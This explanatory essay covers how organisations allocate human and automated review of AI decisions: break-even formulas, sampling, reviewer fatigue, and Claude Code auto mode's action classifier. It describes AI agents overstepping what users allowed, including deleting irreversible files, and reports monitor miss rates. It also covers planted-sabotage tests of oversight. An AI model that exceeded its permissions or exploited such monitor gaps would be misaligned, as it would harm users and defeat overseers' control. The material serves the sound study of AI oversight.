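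Dignity can conflict with accuracy even when everyone is honest. Crootof and colleagues think it might be worth keeping a judge in charge of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, which they call "an immense if". Some predictions would then be worse, and some people might spend longer in prison as a result. A telecommunications company that uses AI to manage its network doesn't face this conflict, because its decisions barely affect anyone's dignity. It could remove a reviewer who made the results worse.

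Acting as the link between a system and its users can also undermine dignity. A clerk in a licensing office who has to say "that's all the computer will let me do" can talk to the customer but can't help, and gets the complaints about a program the clerk didn't choose.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which role they want a person to play, or require a system's designers to do so. A driver who has to stay alert in an automated truck should know whether the purpose is to correct the truck's errors, to preserve a job or to take the blame. Regulators could scrutinize companies less if they support their answer well, and fine those that refuse to answer or give a misleading one. Few companies will admit that they want someone to blame, so a regulator would also have to check how much time, information and authority the driver has.

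## How should limited review time be used?

Reviewers can rarely look at everything, so an organisation has to choose what they review. A review does the most good when the item is likely to be wrong, the reviewer is likely to notice the error, and the error would do a lot of harm.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Reviewing an item is worthwhile if

p × d × H > R + D + W

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and H is the harm this avoids. R is the cost of the reviewer's time, D is the cost of the delay, and W is the average cost per item of wrongly rejecting good ones.

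Suppose an AI system gets 1% of items wrong and each error does $10,000 of harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, saves an average of $13.60 per item, while one who catches 80% saves $80. If each review costs $20, the reviewer must catch at least 20% of errors to break even. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of the good items, at a cost of $500 each, the cost per item rises by about $10 and the break-even catch rate rises to about 30%.

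Timing matters too. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, H is zero no matter how skilled the reviewer is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises organisations to focus review "where it can change the outcome".

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use a similar calculation to decide which comments OpenAI's automated code reviewer should show to programmers. A comment's expected benefit must outweigh the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They accept that the tool will miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

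### Estimating the chance of error

One could let the AI decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that it should ask a person whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

With the figures above, the threshold is 99.8% if the person always gets the answer right. It falls to 99.75% for a person who catches 80% of errors, and to about 98.5% for one who catches 13.6%. A system that is right 99% of the time should therefore consult the person who catches 80% of errors but not the one who catches 13.6%.

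To apply the threshold, the system needs an accurate estimate of how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of conditions. One model's average estimate was 80%, close to its true 78%, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. These models are well behind today's best, which may estimate their accuracy better, but an organisation would still need to test this on its own cases.

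A tool's stated confidence can save reviewers a lot of reading once someone has tested it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to read and would have had to read everything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they would have had to read 49%. The errors in the unread part stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

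A reviewer who underestimates the error rate may check too little and miss errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may not react as sharply, but an advertised accuracy could mislead them in the same way.

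Lijo also has a mathematical model of how long a person should spend checking an AI's work. In this model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the AI improves, so the share of finished work that contains an error stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. If that is right, an organisation that wants fewer errors should make checking easier, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source.

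### Everything, nothing or something in between

If all items were alike, the rule would give the same answer for each, so the organisation should review all or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how this changes when one unreviewed error leads to others. In its example, the average harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review. Reviewing nothing would be best if errors stayed separate, but because they spread, the best share of actions to review is about a fifth. If the harm is 80% of the cost of a review, the best share is 92%.

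This model assumes that reviewers catch every error and never get tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When an automated filter sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the filter sent only 64% of the actions and approved the rest itself, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation shows how extra review can make a system less safe, but not how many cases are too many, because Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

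### Checking a sample

If reading everything costs too much, people can read a random sample. When a share p of items is faulty and a perfect reviewer examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault needs to check 299 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who catches only half of the faults finds them in 0.5% of items, so needs to check 598. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the number is about 2,200.

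In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of calculation to plan a search for flaws in tests of AI agents. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they needed about 75 records if people read them and caught 80% of flaws, or about 120 if a program read them and caught half. A larger sample can make up for a weaker checker, except for kinds of flaws that the checker never catches.

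A run of clean results can also show when it is safe to stop checking. In an example from Lijo, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but causes a loss of ten hours if it gets through. If a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes (ten hours minus the repair time). Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5/590). To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a reviewer has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

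Sampling works well for faults that repeat. In Michigan, wage averaging seems to have produced errors in about a third of the fraud findings that staff had handled, at least among the cases reviewed first. A random sample of eight files would have had a 96% chance of including one of these errors, and correcting the averaging rule would have prevented all the later ones. But the person reading the files would have had to question the rule itself, because an investigator who only checked that colleagues had applied it correctly would have found nothing.

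Sampling is nearly useless for catching a single irreversible action. If one command in 100,000 deletes a team's only copy of its work, a sample of 299 commands has a 0.3% chance of including it, and reading it afterwards won't bring the work back. A person or a program has to check such commands before they run.

Random selection alone is also a poor way to find rare faults. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of contributions would fail a comprehension audit, 14 random audits would have an even chance of finding a failure. They recommend choosing some cases at random and others by warning signs, such as little human review. The random cases are needed to estimate how common failures are overall, because the others are chosen for being more likely to fail.

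### Sorting actions by risk

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically, having a person look at the evidence before confirming medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes sending people the actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact, and limiting how many each reviewer gets in a given period.

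Claude Code's auto mode puts much of this into practice. Its automated check skips file reading and edits in the project folder, which the developer can undo, but covers most other actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After repeated blocks, the software normally returns to manual approval, but it ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

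Automated checks also must not raise too many false alarms. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, a check that flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. If 100 harmful actions were mixed in and the check caught them all, 99% of the flagged actions would still be harmless, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them.

Anthropic faced this trade-off when it built auto mode. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second look at the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A developer would usually know what they had agreed to,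 so people are well placed to catch this kind of error.

With so few false alarms, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks. Three harmless actions in a row should almost never be blocked by chance, although this could happen if an agent keeps retrying the same harmless command. A developer who gets a prompt after several blocks therefore has a better reason to read it than one who has just approved 200 routine commands. Anthropic's figures don't show whether developers read these prompts more carefully.

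Many developers had already cut back on approving commands to save attention. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had rules that let almost any command run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without auto mode, these developers would probably have let commands run with no check at all.

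A developer who no longer approves each command can spend that time reviewing plans and finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because people can judge related actions together. Reviewers can catch a mistaken aim in the plan and faulty code in the result before it goes live. Neither review will stop a harmful command that the agent runs in between, so the automated check is still necessary.

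An organisation can use two reviewers for grave decisions. In the $10,000 example, a first reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves $80 per item. A second who independently catches 80% of the remaining errors saves another $16, less than the $20 cost of the review. If each error did $100,000 of harm, the second review would save $160. This supports reserving double review for high-harm decisions such as identifying a suspect by face recognition, where the EU's AI Act normally requires it.

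### Who answers for the cases no person sees?

The person who chose which cases would go through without human review can be held responsible for that choice. A manager who relies on a check that misses 17% of harmful actions should be able to explain why they accepted that rate and what they did to limit the damage.

Auto mode divides the choice between Anthropic, which built the check and made it the default, and the developer, who decides what to let the agent work on. Anthropic asks users to "use judgment about which tasks and environments they run autonomously". That seems fair to a developer who knows how often the check fails, but less fair to one who never changed the default setting and assumes the software is safe.

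People who look only at the cases the check flagged can't properly answer for the rest. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers recommend 200 of the 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of those 200. The 60% acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the other 800 papers were good.

The overlap between the first two reviewers' picks helps estimate how many good papers they both missed. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't recommend, the first reviewer alone picked 30, the second alone picked 30, and both picked 6. The first therefore found 6 of the second's 36 picks, or one in six. If the two judged independently, the first also found one in six of the good papers that the second missed. Since the first found 30 of these, there would be 180 in total, and both reviewers would have missed 150. If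 they tend to like the same papers, they missed even more. Reading some of the rejected papers is the only way to check. Experts who read 192 of the 800 rejected papers should find at least 36 good ones.

Shared blind spots are a particular worry when one AI model checks another. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. They find the similar rates encouraging, but the rates cover only problems the reviewer raised, so they leave out any flaw that the model overlooks both when writing the code and when reviewing it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee.

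People may be most useful for finding faults that nobody has seen before. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent system in which some failures produced plausible but wrong output. People had found about 70% of 22 past incidents by looking at the output as a user would. The developers then built an automated observer that checks every day for the kinds of failure they already knew. It caught none of the four test failures they had kept out of its design. Four is a small sample, but it makes sense to automate the checks for known faults so that people can spend their time looking for new ones.

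### Can better design help reviewers?

The catch rate in the review rule can be raised, and many researchers have suggested ways to do it. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction at important moments, such as asking reviewers to record their own view first or to state the assumption their approval rests on. They also propose moving people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills. The reviewer should not benefit from approval.

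Mitchell and colleagues take most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation and do not test them on AI agents. Recording an answer first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Friction also takes time. If it doubled the cost of a review from $20 to $40, the reviewer in the earlier example would have to catch more than 40% of errors to make it worthwhile. Practice without AI also takes review time, but it shows how well people do unaided, which an organisation needs to know to judge whether the AI is helping.

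Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most started re-marking everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards, they wanted to concentrate on cases such as unusual answers, tests with full marks or none, and students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. Some also preferred the tests that were easiest or most fun to check.

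Two of the four groups designed a screen with no "accept" or "reject" button for each test, to avoid encouraging people to re-mark every test. These were paper designs, and the workshops did not test whether they would help anyone find more errors.

In their three-month study of statistics tutors, Faas and colleagues tried some similar ideas in real work. After about two months, they made six changes, which let tutors, among other things, filter the conversations, share interesting ones with each other and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the AI assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. The tutors used the new version for about three weeks.

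The reviewers liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them choose the conversations they found most stimulating, which made a repetitive job more bearable. But conversations chosen this way are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. An organisation could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the others at random.

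Changing the interface could not settle what counted as a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard, but someone has to choose it and take responsibility for it. They studied only eight tutors and asked them about their experience of the work. They did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether people who enjoy reviewing more also do it better.

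### How can an organisation tell whether review works?

The most direct test is to plant errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. This estimates d, which is needed to apply the review rule. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a version for AI companies, in which a model is instructed to sabotage research and the company records how often its oversight catches the sabotage. The paper notes that such a controlled experiment does not quite measure oversight of real work. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and they include only the kinds that somebody has thought of. Reviewers who know that errors have been planted may also look harder than usual.

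Judging one reviewer takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Combining a whole team's results gives a more useful figure. The organisation also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it.

Another method is to have a second person review a random sample without seeing the first decision. This can find real errors, including good items that the first reviewer rejected. But each second review takes as long as the first, and two people who agree may both be wrong. When they disagree, as the tutors might have, it may be because nobody has told them what standard to use.

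Time per case is easier to measure, because the software usually records it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complicated. But experienced reviewers get faster for good reasons. A file can also stay open while the reviewer is away, so an hour is only weak evidence that somebody read it. Very short times are more informative, because eight seconds is strong evidence that nobody read a twelve-page file.

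Following up approved cases shows what happened, including harm from errors that nobody thought to plant, but it can take a long time. The past incidents in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Some harm never comes to light, for example when an honest person loses a benefit and doesn't appeal. A random audit of finished cases would find more of this harm than waiting for complaints. Rejected actions often leave nothing to follow up.

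All of this involves monitoring people at work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge individual performance. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. They suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or more training. If reviewers could lose their bonus for a miss, they would have a good reason to spend their limited time looking for planted errors, even when the real ones look different.
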